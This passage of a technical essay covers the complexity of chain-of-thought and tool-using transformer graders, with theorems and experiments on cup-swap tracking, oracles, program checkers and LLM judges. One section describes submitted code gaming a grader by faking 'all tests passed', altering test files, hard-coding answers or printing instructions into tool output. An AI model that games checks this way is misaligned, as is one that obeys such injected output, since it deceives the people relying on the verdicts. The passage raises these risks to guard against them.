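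The proof for polynomial chains, by Merrill and Sabharwal, simulates a Turing machine. Each token records the symbol the head wrote, the new state and the head's move. The chain is the same log of changes that an author could submit as a certificate, except that the grader writes it. As Kolaitis and Sengupta outline, the network needs three operations to work out the next entry:

1. Add up all previous moves to find the head's position.
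2. Find the latest earlier step at which the head was at that position.
3. Read the symbol written at that step.

For example, if the head has moved right, right and left, it is one cell to the right of its start. It was last there at step 2, so it now reads the symbol it wrote at step 2. The feed-forward part then looks up the rule for that symbol and the machine's current state.

The first operation is harder than it looks because attention computes averages rather than sums, so position 3 appears as 0.3 after 10 steps and as 0.075 after 40. But the network can also compute 1/t, where t is the number of steps, and scale the pair (position/t, 1/t) to a fixed length. The pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.075, 0.025) have the same direction, so they are identical after scaling and attention can match them.

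Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for every input length, while Li and colleagues allow a different one for each length, so that polynomial-length chains give P/poly. In both cases, reasoning supplies the sequential steps that a one-pass grader lacks, so the textbook polynomial-time verifier becomes a suitable model again. The verifier's limits also apply to the grader. Unless P equals NP, a grader with a polynomial-length chain cannot decide every 3-SAT list without help, so the author should still supply a satisfying assignment.

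### How many tokens a problem needs

If TC0 and NC1 differ, no chain of length c log n can track the cups for every n, whatever the constant c. He and colleagues conjecture that a log-precision transformer needs on the order of n/log n tokens. The conjecture can hold only if the network's width is limited. With polynomially wide vectors, one pass can combine about (log n)² swaps using two rounds of table look-ups. Another theorem by Li and colleagues shows that such a network can perform any TC0 computation at each step of a chain, so about n/(log n)² tokens would be enough.

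According to He and colleagues, Amiri and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers with unique hard attention need a chain of thought whose length is proportional to n to compute parity. This bound does not apply to softmax transformers, which can compute parity in a single pass.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that longer chains keep adding power. For any well-behaved function r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0, chains of length r(n)^(1+ε) solve problems that chains of length r(n) cannot, up to constant factors. The theorem requires no unproved assumption. The proof that n² tokens are stronger than n goes roughly as follows:

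1. A chain of t tokens can carry out any program of t steps. A program needs about t² steps to simulate the chain, because each token attends to all earlier ones.
2. By the classical time hierarchy theorem, some problem takes a program n³ steps and cannot be solved in about n². Chains of length n³ therefore solve it, and chains of length n do not.
3. Suppose that n tokens were as good as n². Take any problem that needs n³ tokens, and lengthen each input of length m with m^1.5 meaningless stars. The new length N is about m^1.5, so m³ tokens are only about N². By the supposition, about N tokens are then enough.
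4. A transformer can write the stars itself and then apply this shorter method. In total it writes on the order of m^1.5 tokens, which is less than m². So n² tokens would be as good as n³, and n would be as good as n³, which contradicts step 2.

For smaller ε, the same argument needs more rounds of padding. Le and colleagues' main technical work was showing that a transformer can write the padding and ignore it at the right moments. The theorem does not give the number of tokens for any particular check or cover chains shorter than the submission.

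### Many short chains or one long one

A common alternative to a long chain is to sample many short ones and take a majority vote. If the chains have constant length, the whole procedure stays in TC0, just like a vote over immediate verdicts.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a graph in which a starting point s is connected to exactly one of two targets, and the model must say which. With one chain of polynomial length, the model can search the graph and always answer correctly. If L is not contained in TC0, the accuracy of a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length tends to one half, the same as guessing.

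They prove a larger gap in a simplified model, in which each step of a chain can only look up the neighbours of one point it has already reached. The network is a series of d junctions, with a short route of length l and a long route of length 2l from each junction to the next. A chain slightly longer than 2ld succeeds almost always. A chain slightly shorter than 1.5ld does little better than guessing when d is large, even though the shortest path has length only ld. The number of shorter chains needed for a majority vote grows exponentially with d, so one chain about a third longer can replace exponentially many. Nobody has proved that this model's restrictions apply to transformers, so the exponential gap remains unproven for graders.

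Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers on networks of this kind, with dead ends added. For networks of depth 5, a model trained on complete searches, including the wrong turns, always found a valid path. A model trained to write only a path succeeded 11.16% of the time, and one trained to write the shortest path 0.0% of the time. The last model behaved as if it chose at random at each junction, which gives a success rate of 1/768. With a perfect checker to pick out a valid path, it would need about 2,300 samples for a 95% chance of finding one. By the same formula, it would need more than two million samples at depth 10.

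Three language models, each with 32 billion parameters, needed roughly 1,000 tokens of reasoning to do better than chance on a similar task, and extra samples helped only after that point. Once the reasoning chains were long enough, adding samples was a better use of computation than lengthening the chains. A vote among graders can correct occasional mistakes only if the graders have enough steps to do the task.

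### What happens when the chain is erased

He and colleagues prove three theorems about models that already reason, regardless of how a developer trained them. Each theorem compares a model's accuracy with the task's ceiling, which is the best accuracy any constant-depth circuit can reach.

The necessity theorem concerns replacing the finished chain with text that does not depend on it, such as filler or a repetition of the question. The passes that wrote the chain then have no influence on the answer, which is produced by a constant-depth replacement followed by one forward pass. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed the ceiling.

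The depth theorem implies that a constant-depth procedure can't closely imitate the chains of a model whose accuracy is well above the ceiling. Let η be the total variation distance between the imitations and the model's own chains, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Replacing the model's chains with the imitations changes its accuracy by at most η. The whole computation then has constant depth, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. Therefore η must be at least the model's original accuracy minus the ceiling. If a model tracks random even rearrangements of five cups with 90% accuracy and the ceiling is 1.7%, η is at least 0.883. This means a developer can't compress the reasoning into a fixed number of tokens, or a fixed number of hidden vectors that the network feeds back to itself, and keep that accuracy at every input length.

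One forward pass produces the answer, so by the locality theorem a constant-depth circuit can compute it from the input and the finished chain. All the sequential work is in the chain, but the theorem doesn't require the chain to be an honest or readable account of that work.

### Small transformers with and without a chain

To test the theorems, He and colleagues trained small transformers on random lists of 8 to 128 even rearrangements of five objects. Guessing among the 60 possible results is right 1.67% of the time. Models trained to write every running product reached 100% accuracy at every length. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the running products, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%.

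Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer did not change this. On lists of 32 rearrangements, the resulting models scored 71% to 80% with their chains of thought and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

Without written working, the models could follow only a limited number of rearrangements, which grew with their depth, even though their training included the correct product at every position. With eight layers, accuracy was still 88.6% on lists of 64, a length at which the four-layer models' accuracy had collapsed. Models trained to answer immediately, with the final answer as the only target, learned essentially nothing, even when adding eight numbers modulo 60, which a constant-depth circuit can do.

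A model without a chain may therefore fail because of its training rather than a lack of depth. Another control task supports this. It also has 60 possible results, and its ceiling is 100% even though the order of the list matters. Models without a chain scored 25% on lists of 128 items, because they had learned the part of the result that counting determines and guessed among the four remaining possibilities.

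### Open reasoning models

He and colleagues posed the same problem in words to four Qwen3 models. An object goes through a series of rotations, the prompt contains a table of what each rotation does, and the model must name the final orientation from 60 possibilities. The models could write at most 2,048 tokens of reasoning, and each was tested on 200 problems for each series length.

| Model | 4 rotations | 6 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
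|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45% | 26% | 17% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 37% | 29% | 4% |

With filler in place of the chain, no model scored above 3% at any length. Reasoning helped only from 512 tokens on.

He and colleagues connect the decline with length to their depth theorem, but the controls suggest a simpler cause. On addition modulo 60, presented in the same form, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 60% at four steps to 1% at sixteen, even though a constant-depth circuit could solve that task at any length. The models seem to have worked through every list step by step, whether or not a shortcut existed, and then run out of tokens or made mistakes.

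Accuracy fell most on mathematics. Four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters answered questions from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Replacing the chain with filler reduced their accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the AIME problems from 2024 and 69 on those from 2025.

When Qwen3-32B kept only the first part of its chain on the 2024 problems, accuracy followed how often that part already contained the answer:

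| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Answer already in that part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The model could rarely finish the remaining work in one pass. Shuffling individual tokens did as much damage as erasing the chain, but shuffling whole sentences did little. The same pattern appeared in 19 other versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning, including some trained with random rewards. He and colleagues excluded three more versions because their forced answers did not depend on the chain at all.

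These losses do not measure how many of the problems need sequential work. Nobody knows the ceiling for MATH-500 or AIME, and a model accustomed to reasoning may answer badly after filler even when one pass could have solved the problem. He et al. expected filler to do almost no harm on the control tasks with a ceiling of 100%, but report that they were wrong. When Qwen3-32B counted marked items in a text, the longest filler reduced its accuracy from 97% to 17%. Unless the ceiling is known to be low, a low score after erasure does not prove that the chain was necessary, though a high score does prove that it was unnecessary.

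He and colleagues also saved only summary figures, not the chains themselves, so nobody can check where the reasoning went wrong.

### From solving to judging

These experiments measure how well models find answers, while a grader must judge someone else's. If a grader works out the result itself and compares it with the claim, its verdict is only as reliable as its own chain of thought. Suppose Qwen3-32B graded lists of eight rotations this way, and its wrong results were spread evenly over the other 59 orientations. It would accept 29% of right claims and about 1% of random wrong ones, so its accuracy would be 64% on a test set with equal numbers of each. Its accuracy would be 81% with four rotations but only 53% with twelve, because the model finds the right orientation for twelve just 7.5% of the time. Nearly all its errors would be rejections of correct claims.

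The task most like a verdict in these experiments is a yes-or-no version of parity, in which the model reads a series of coin flips and outputs which side is up. Guessing is correct about 50% of the time.

| Model | 4 steps, with chain | 4 steps, filler | 16 steps, with chain | 16 steps, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 46% | 70% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 46% | 56% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 46% | 51% | 49% |
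| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 56% | 91% | 48% |

Reasoning barely helped Qwen3-8B, and it helped Qwen3-14B greatly at four steps but hardly at all at sixteen. Neither a model's size nor its ability to reason predicts the gain, so a buyer has to measure it on the actual grading task. Reasoning also adds little when one pass is already enough. On the shortest counting problems, Qwen3-32B scored 99% with its reasoning chain and 97% with filler.

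A fair comparison would give the same submissions to one model under three conditions: with its own reasoning, with filler in place of that reasoning, and in a mode trained to answer immediately. The third condition is needed because filler may disrupt a model trained to answer after reasoning. The wrong claims should include some that pass the easy tests, such as orders of the cups with the right parity. The comparison could also test whether the grader does better when it is given the claimed answer only after finishing its own derivation, since a claim in the prompt might steer the reasoning.

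### A token budget for the cups

Suppose the grader writes one line per swap, with the line number, the swap and the new order, as in "2. 2–5: BECDA". At about 12 tokens per line, 128 swaps take 1,536 tokens and 1,000 swaps take 12,000. If each swap in the prompt takes another five tokens, a context window of 256,000 tokens has room for about 15,000 swaps.

| Plan for 128 swaps | Tokens written | What to expect |
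|---|---|---|
| 101 immediate verdicts and a vote | 101 | No more depth than one immediate verdict |
| The order after every fourth swap | 384 | Possible in principle, but small networks failed to learn it |
| The order after every swap | 1,536 | Correct if every line is correct |
| Three complete chains and a vote | 4,608 | Corrects some occasional mistakes |
| Free-form reasoning at 256 tokens per swap | 32,768 | Depends on the model |

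The last row uses the rate available to the Qwen3 models, 2,048 tokens for eight rotations. Swapping two of five letters is much easier than using a table of 60 orientations, so a fixed format should need far fewer tokens.

The limit on reasoning must grow with the list. A grader with a fixed limit of 2,048 tokens reaches it after 170 swaps and must handle the rest in a single pass. A trained grader may also fail on chains longer than those in its training data, even if the limit allows them.

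Accuracy per line matters as much as the number of tokens. If one line in 1,000 is wrong, and mistakes are independent and never cancel out, a chain for 128 swaps is right 88% of the time and a chain for 1,000 swaps only 37%. To reach 95% on 128 swaps, the grader can get at most about one line in 2,500 wrong. A majority vote of three independent chains, each right 88% of the time, is right about 96% of the time. It therefore makes sense to complete one chain first and use any remaining tokens to repeat it.

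## Giving the grader tools

A grader that writes out 1,000 orders of the cups can make a mistake on any line. A Python interpreter does the same work in about a millisecond and, barring bugs, without mistakes. To use a tool like this, the grader writes a query. Ordinary software passes the query to the tool and adds the answer to the grader's input before the next forward pass.

### Tool calls as oracle gates

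In complexity theory, an oracle is an outside procedure that answers a query in one step. A circuit queries an oracle for a function f through an extra type of gate, called an f-gate, which takes a string of bits and outputs the value of f on that string. A constant-depth circuit with f-gates still has polynomial size, and each f-gate adds only one to its depth, however long f takes to compute.

Take a tool called RUN. It receives a program, an input and a string of t ones, and outputs 1 if the program accepts the input within t steps. This problem is P-complete. Now take any problem in P, and a program p that decides it in at most n^k steps. A circuit for inputs of length n can decide it with a single call:

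1. Store the text of p as fixed bits.
2. Copy the input next to it and add n^k ones.
3. Feed the whole string to one RUN gate and output the answer.

The circuit only has to copy its input, so a grader much weaker than TC0 could do this too. A polynomial-time program can simulate every RUN gate, so uniform constant-depth circuits with RUN gates decide exactly the problems in P, whether they make one call or many. The string of ones keeps the step limit in proportion to the length of the query. If the query gave the limit as an ordinary number, a 30-digit limit could allow more than 10^28 steps.

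This works only if the grader can write the query and read the answer. P-completeness alone does not guarantee that the grader can write the query, because the translation may need a program with about log n bits of memory, which TC0 circuits may be unable to replace. For the usual P-complete problems, the translation is regular enough for the grader to do. To use a tool that evaluates circuits, for example, the grader can describe the Cook–Levin table as a circuit, because every window gets the same small group of gates. But a tool that only compares two orders of the cups is useless to a one-pass grader, which would first have to find the final order. If a tool only deletes neighbouring swaps that cancel out and returns the rest, the grader can't read the answer from that list, because it still has to track the cups through the remaining swaps.

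Copying 1,000 swaps into a query takes 5,000 tokens at five tokens per swap, and the grader could miscopy any swap. Having software give the tool direct access to the submission is safer, because the grader then writes only the program.

### One call, independent calls and dependent calls

Tool calls are independent if the grader can write all the queries before it sees any answer, and dependent if a query uses earlier answers.

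Suppose a tool called STEP takes an order of the cups and one swap, and returns the new order. A thousand independent calls do not get the grader to the end of the list, because each query after the first needs the order returned by the one before it. With dependent calls, the grader can put each answer into the next query and track the cups through n swaps in n calls. However, this also gives it n more forward passes, which it could have used to work out the orders without the tool. With a constant number of rounds of calls, the grader stays in TC0, because a small lookup table can replace each STEP gate.

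With a tool that decides whether a 3-SAT list is satisfiable, a program can solve any NP problem in one call. Polynomially many independent calls can do more, but about log n calls that depend on earlier answers can replace n independent ones. The program first uses binary search to find k, the number of satisfiable lists among the n. Each step takes one call because "at least m of these lists are satisfiable" is itself an NP question. One last call checks whether some k of the lists have satisfying assignments and the program would accept if the tool had returned "yes" for exactly those k.

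A longer series of dependent calls can find the exact cost of the cheapest delivery plan. The program asks whether some plan costs at most the midpoint of the current range, then repeats this on the half that contains the minimum. A cost with 100 digits takes about 330 calls. Nobody knows how to replace such a series with polynomially many independent calls.

| Tool | One call | Many independent calls | Many dependent calls |
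|---|---|---|---|
| STEP: apply one swap | Stays in TC0 | Stays in TC0 | Enough to track the cups |
| RUN: run a program for t steps | All of P | All of P | All of P |
| 3-SAT solver | All of NP | As much as about log n dependent calls | Exact minimum costs |

### What recent theorems add

The oracle model does not account for the length of the query, which can be the main constraint in practice. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, therefore compare models with a fixed token budget that covers the prompt, the model's own text and everything sent to and from the tool. Lin and Xu prove that, for large enough problems, an interpreter lets a model carry out strategies that would not otherwise fit in its budget. For example, a program that loops over ten million numbers to check each one takes a few dozen tokens, but describing each check in words takes at least ten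 million tokens.

The proof relies on examples of this kind and compares two ways of running the same algorithm. It does not rule out that the model without tools could use a shorter method, such as the formula for the sum of the first ten million numbers. The advantage of tools is also smaller when the data is long. If each swap takes five tokens in the prompt, a context window of 256,000 tokens has room for about 51,000 swaps when a tool tracks the cups, and about 15,000 when the grader writes out their order after each swap.

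Lin and Xu also consider a function whose random values are available only through the tool. Without the tool, a model gets an m-bit value right with probability only 2^(−m). This result fits a search engine better than an interpreter, because a model could in principle work out the interpreter's results in text.

Memory limits recurrent models, including state-space models. In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a model with B bits of state as a machine with at most 2^B states. If the tool is also a finite-state machine, with M possible memory contents and a fixed set of commands and answers, a model with about log₂ M extra bits of state can do without the tool by also keeping track of the tool's memory.

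A tool that reads the list of swaps and remembers the current row of cups can be in only 120 states, so a recurrent model with a flexible enough update rule can replace it with seven bits of state. A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't solve the problem by itself, but one call to the same tool would solve it. So the value of a tool depends on whether the grader lacks depth or memory.

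A tool with unlimited memory helps recurrent models too. Zubić and colleagues show that a fixed controller can simulate any Turing machine if it can read, write and move on an unbounded tape. Without the tape, checking whether two n-bit strings are equal takes at least 2^n states (more than a million for 20 bits), because the machine has to store the whole first string while it reads the second. One small controller can do this check for every n if it has the tape. These theorems do not limit the number of tool calls or show that training would find such a controller.

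*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which the number of likely answers grows with the size of the problem, such as adding long numbers. The paper proves that a model with fixed memory fails at these tasks once the problems are large enough, even with a chain of thought of any length and one tool call. If the model can call a memory tool any number of times, it can learn any computable task of this kind from suitable training data.

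The negative theorem does not apply to a grader that only accepts or rejects, because a verdict has just two possible values. But fixed memory still limits the queries such a grader can send to a tool. After it reads the submission, its query can depend on what it read in at most 2^B different ways, so it cannot copy a long list of swaps into a single call.

Malach and colleagues also trained models to imitate hand-written procedures that use a memory tool. Mamba, a state-space model, trained on sums of numbers with up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. It also trained on networks of logical operations with up to 10 nodes and was right 98% of the time on networks with 1,000 nodes, while Pythia, a transformer, was right 5% of the time.

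Some papers reverse the roles and make the language model the oracle. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (Wang, 2026) analyses an ordinary program that can query a language model, counting each call as one step and measuring resource use in tokens. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) extends this to models that remember earlier calls and use tools. This setup naturally describes a system in which software runs the check and consults a grader only on points that require judgement.

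### Wrong queries and untrusted code

A correct answer from the tool leads to a wrong verdict if the query does not match the claim. Suppose the grader's program takes the swap 1–2 to mean "exchange cups A and B, wherever they are" instead of "exchange the cups at positions 1 and 2". On the example list, the row goes from ABCDE to BACDE, then EACDB, and ends as ECADB instead of the correct CEBDA.

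This mistake always gives the inverse of the right rearrangement. The inverse has the same parity, so the parity test never catches the mistake. The program is right on every list with one swap and on 40% of random lists with two. On long random lists, it is right 27% of the time if the number of swaps is even and 17% if it is odd. A few tests on short lists could easily miss the error.

A grader can run a submitted program in an interpreter to determine whether it prints CEBDA on a given input. This creates another risk, because the program may be able to influence the evidence about whether it is correct. It could print "all tests passed", end the process before the tests run, alter the test files or contain a table of answers to known tests. It could also print instructions for the grader, which receives them as part of the tool's output.

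*R2V Agent* (2026) describes a verifier that runs submitted code in an isolated process and lowers the score if the code uses a table of hard-coded answers or hides its own errors. Given one successful and one failed attempt, it scores the successful one higher about 86% of the time. Isolation protects the machine, but the software that compares the results should also run outside the submitted code's process, on inputs the code's author has not seen.

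Refusing to run the code also has a drawback. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), authors can exploit a preference for length in judges that only read source code, and a judge that observes the running program is more resistant to this.

### Checking the tool's answer

The tool itself may be faulty. In the 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checkers for this situation. Let P be a program that is supposed to compute a function f. A checker receives an input x, may call P on any inputs it likes, and must meet two conditions with high probability:

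- if P is right on every input, the checker accepts P(x);
- if P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it.

If P is right on x but wrong on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject the answer. The checker must also do less work than computing f, not counting the time P spends on the calls. Otherwise it could compute f again, perhaps with the same mistake.

Suppose a tool returns C as the product of two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns. The schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes at most three million. If C is wrong, the results differ with probability at least 1/2. Repeating the check with 20 independent random vectors misses an error less than once in a million times and takes at most 60 million multiplications.

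For a one-pass grader, the depth of the checker matters more than the number of multiplications. In *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking*, Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues designed checkers with less circuit depth than the best possible program for the function, including constant-depth checkers for determinants and matrix inverses.

The cups also have a constant-depth checker, because the protocol with a disguised list and a decoy works on a tool just as it does on an author. The disguise can also correct a faulty tool's answers. Suppose the tool accepts lists of arbitrary rearrangements and is right on 95% of random lists. The grader disguises its list five times, with fresh random rearrangements each time, sends all five versions, removes the disguises from the answers and takes the most common result. Each version is a uniformly random list, so each answer has a 5% chance of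 being wrong. The chance that at least three of the five are wrong is only 0.12%, even for a list that the tool always gets wrong when the grader sends it undisguised.

If the tool can show its work, the grader does not need random choices. A program that prints the order after every swap gives the grader a certificate it can check in one pass, and a 3-SAT solver can return a satisfying assignment. None of these methods detects a mistake in translating the problem into a query, because they test the answer only against the query that the tool received.

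### Judges with and without tools

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave web search and code execution to judges that had to choose the better of two responses. A language model first decided which tools suited the responses, and if none did, the system used an ordinary judge's verdict.

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave judges a Python interpreter and tested them on PPE Correctness, a benchmark that covers mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. The judge compares two responses in the pairwise version and scores each one separately in the pointwise version.

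| Study | Judge | Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | GPT-4o, simple prompt | Long factual answers | 63% | 81% |
| Findeis and colleagues | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | Long factual answers | 78% | 80% |
| Findeis and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo, simple prompt | Competition programming | 31% | 71% |
| Findeis and colleagues | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | Competition programming | 38% | 72% |
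| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, pairwise | PPE Correctness | 65.5% | 65.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, pointwise | PPE Correctness | 61.1% | 56.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairwise | PPE Correctness | 74.8% | 78.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, pointwise | PPE Correctness | 61.9% | 67.1% |

On factual answers, the detailed prompt alone raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 15 percentage points, almost as much as the tools did. Anyone who compares a tool-using judge with a poorly prompted one will therefore overestimate the value of the tools. The tools helped much more on competition programming. Without them, the judges did worse than chance because they tended to prefer incorrect programs by GPT-4 to correct ones from the original dataset. With tools, the judges still chose wrongly more than a quarter of the time.

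Tools did not always help. On 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the detailed prompt without tools beat every version with them. On simple programming tasks, where the judges were already nearly perfect, tools reduced accuracy by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 failures of the tool-using system. The system had picked the wrong tool in 9 of them, and in 18 the judge was wrong with or without tools.

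Giving Qwen3-8B a code interpreter without further training barely changed its accuracy in pairwise comparisons but lowered it in pointwise scoring, mostly because accuracy on instruction following fell from 57.4% to 34.0%. Xu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train TIR-Judge, which earned the full reward only if its verdict was right, its output had the required format and its code ran without errors in at most three calls. The 8-billion-parameter version trained without examples from a stronger model reached 75.7% accuracy on pairwise comparisons and 70.3% on pointwise scoring.

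This training could have improved the judge's reasoning as well as its use of tools, so Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with tools did better on reasoning and instruction following, and the one without did slightly better on chat and safety. *AgentV-RL* (2026) also separates the two effects. Its structured verification method clearly beat the base model even without tools, and adding Python improved the results further on two sets of mathematics problems.

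Training also reduced the syntax error rate in the judge's code from 4.95% to 1.20%. These figures don't include code that runs but checks the wrong thing.

One of Xu and colleagues' examples asked for a letter written entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. Qwen3-8B without tools counted 23 Os in the first response and 20 in the second, and preferred the second. TIR-Judge ran code that counted 58 and 60 and found that the second response was not entirely in capitals, so it chose the first. Counting is in TC0, so the tool made up for something the judge had failed to learn rather than for a lack of depth. The judges in both studies could also reason in text, so the experiments do not measure how much a tool adds to a single forward pass.

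A program written in advance can be more reliable than a judge that decides what to inspect. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hard-coded verifiers agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 attempts at computer tasks, while a language-model judge agreed on 95. The verifiers had better evidence because they read the exact state of the application, while the judge worked from parts of the record.

### The cups as a short program

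This Python function checks a claim about the cups for a list of any length:

```python
def check(swaps, claim):
    row = list("ABCDE")
    for i, j in swaps:
        row[i-1], row[j-1] = row[j-1], row[i-1]
    return "".join(row) == claim
```

An ordinary computer can perform a million swaps in less than a second. At five tokens each, the swaps would not fit in the grader's context window, but the function can read them from a file.

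The example list (1–2, 2–5, 1–3) is a good first test. The function should accept CEBDA and reject ECADB, the result of exchanging cups by name. The list also shows whether the programmer forgot to subtract 1 from the positions. Python counts places from 0, so a row of five cups has no place 5, and such a program stops with an error. On a list without position 5, the same program would run normally and often give a wrong verdict.

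If the swaps arrive in a fixed format, software can run the function on every submission without a grader. A grader becomes useful when the author describes the swaps in prose, because it can turn "she exchanged the two outer cups" into (1, 5). It can translate each such sentence separately, so constant depth is enough. But "she exchanged A with the cup to its right" refers to a position that depends on all the earlier swaps. In that case, the grader should write an instruction for the program to find A in the current row, rather than work out the position itself.

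## Training a checker and testing it on longer inputs

A Python function that checks ten swaps correctly will normally check ten thousand correctly too, because it repeats the same instructions. A trained grader may fail on inputs longer than those it was trained on, even if some setting of its weights would perform the check at every length. Training may stop at a different setting that gives the same verdicts on the training data but wrong ones elsewhere.

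### Shortcuts to automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time and changes state according to a fixed table. The row of five cups is an automaton with 120 states. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied how a transformer can work out an automaton's states without going through them one by one. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input length T. They look for shortcuts of polynomial width, which rules out a table of all possible inputs.

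Every automaton has a shortcut with depth proportional to log T, which combines neighbouring steps in pairs, like the logarithmic-depth circuit for the cups. Constant depth is enough for solvable automata, whose transitions contain no non-solvable group, such as the group of rearrangements of five objects. By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, one can build any solvable automaton from counters that return to zero after a fixed number of steps and memory cells that the input can overwrite. A single layer can simulate either part, so the number of layers depends on the number of states, not on T. A constant-depth shortcut for any non-solvable automaton would imply that TC0 equals NC1.

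One layer is enough for two cups and a list of "swap" and "leave" entries. Attention counts the swaps, and the feed-forward part looks up whether the count is odd.

For example, take a row of three cups, and suppose each entry in the list either rotates the row (ABC becomes CAB) or reverses it (ABC becomes CBA). A reversal followed by a rotation has the same effect as a backward rotation followed by a reversal, so the first layer counts the reversals before each rotation and marks the rotation as backward if the count is odd. The second layer subtracts the number of backward rotations from the number of forward ones, divides by three, and rotates the row by the remainder. It then reverses the row if the total number of reversals is odd. For the list "rotate, reverse, rotate", the two rotations cancel and the single reversal gives CBA.

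Training can find shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using lists of 100 symbols labeled with the correct state at every position. For every automaton, including the one for five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new lists of the same kind. More complicated automata needed more layers, and training was unstable. Some runs got worse as they continued.

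Graders rarely receive such complete labels. When Liu and colleagues revealed only some of the states during training, transformers sometimes failed to learn a good solution for five objects, while LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, remained accurate. A grader trained only on final verdicts gets even less information. In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers trained only on final answers failed to learn a shallow circuit that they could have implemented.

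### How a learned shortcut fails

The shortcut for two cups depends on a table of odd and even numbers, and training fills in only the numbers that come up. Suppose each entry in a random list has a one-half chance of being a swap. Among a million lists of 100 entries, the expected number with 75 or more swaps is less than one. Training on these lists therefore provides no evidence about the right answer for 80 swaps, although a person who understood the rule would find 80 no harder than 50.

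Liu and colleagues observed this failure. Accuracy fell as they moved the frequency of swaps away from one half, and the errors occurred at counts that were rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on lists longer than those in training, for both parity and nested brackets. Randomly shifting the position encodings during training, so that training covered every position used in testing, helped but did not solve the problem. Transformers that wrote down the states one by one, with attention biased towards recent tokens, stayed accurate when the swap frequency or list length changed.

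A change in the distribution of inputs can therefore make a grader fail even if their length stays the same. For example, a grader trained only on random lists of cup swaps may fail on lists that mostly swap the same two cups.

### Which checks carry over to longer inputs

Later work has tried to predict which tasks allow length generalization, where a transformer still performs correctly on inputs longer than any in training. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues conjectured that these are the tasks that can be solved by a short program in RASP-L, a version of RASP that restricts how a program may use positions. The conjecture agreed with experiments, but RASP-L was not completely defined, so it was hard to prove that a task had no RASP-L program.

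*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a theorem about an idealised learner. For each n, the learner considers transformers that have room for n tokens and are right on every input of up to n/2 tokens. It picks the simplest of these, or one very nearly as simple. A transformer counts as less simple if it has more layers, more heads, higher precision, larger weights or attention to distant positions.

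Suppose one algorithm solves the task at every length and uses positions in only two ways: it may look back a fixed distance, or test the remainder of a position after division by a fixed number. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The algorithm's complexity, measured by the learner's penalties, stays below some limit as n grows.
2. Only finitely many algorithms of this kind lie below the limit.
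3. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once n/2 exceeds all these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.
4. From then on, the learner's choice is right on all inputs of up to n tokens, twice the length it was trained on.

Every C-RASP program meets the condition, even if it also uses positions in these two ways, so the guarantee covers majority and bracket balance. Huang, Yang and colleagues prove that even the extended version of C-RASP cannot express parity or find the last swap that touched position 3, so the guarantee does not cover those tasks.

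Parity is difficult to extend to longer lists because the shortcut changes with the length. After attention has averaged the list, a majority vote needs only one threshold, at one half, whatever the length n, while parity needs n thresholds, one between each possible count and the next. With 1,000 entries, 500 swaps and 501 swaps give averages of 0.500 and 0.501 but require opposite verdicts. A feed-forward part with 1,000 thresholds has too few for 2,000 entries. Chiang and Cholak's softmax construction for parity doesn't need a threshold for each count, but its position encodings also change with the length. Suitable weights exist for each length, but examples of one length do not determine the weights for the next.

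A second argument rules out many other checks. If an input of 2N tokens is split in the middle, an algorithm of the kind the theorem requires can pass at most C log N bits from the first half to the second, where C does not depend on N. Testing whether two arbitrary lists are identical takes far more, since a list of 1,000 swaps contains about 3,300 bits. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee on longer lists for a grader that must compare an author's copy of the swaps with the original without line numbers.

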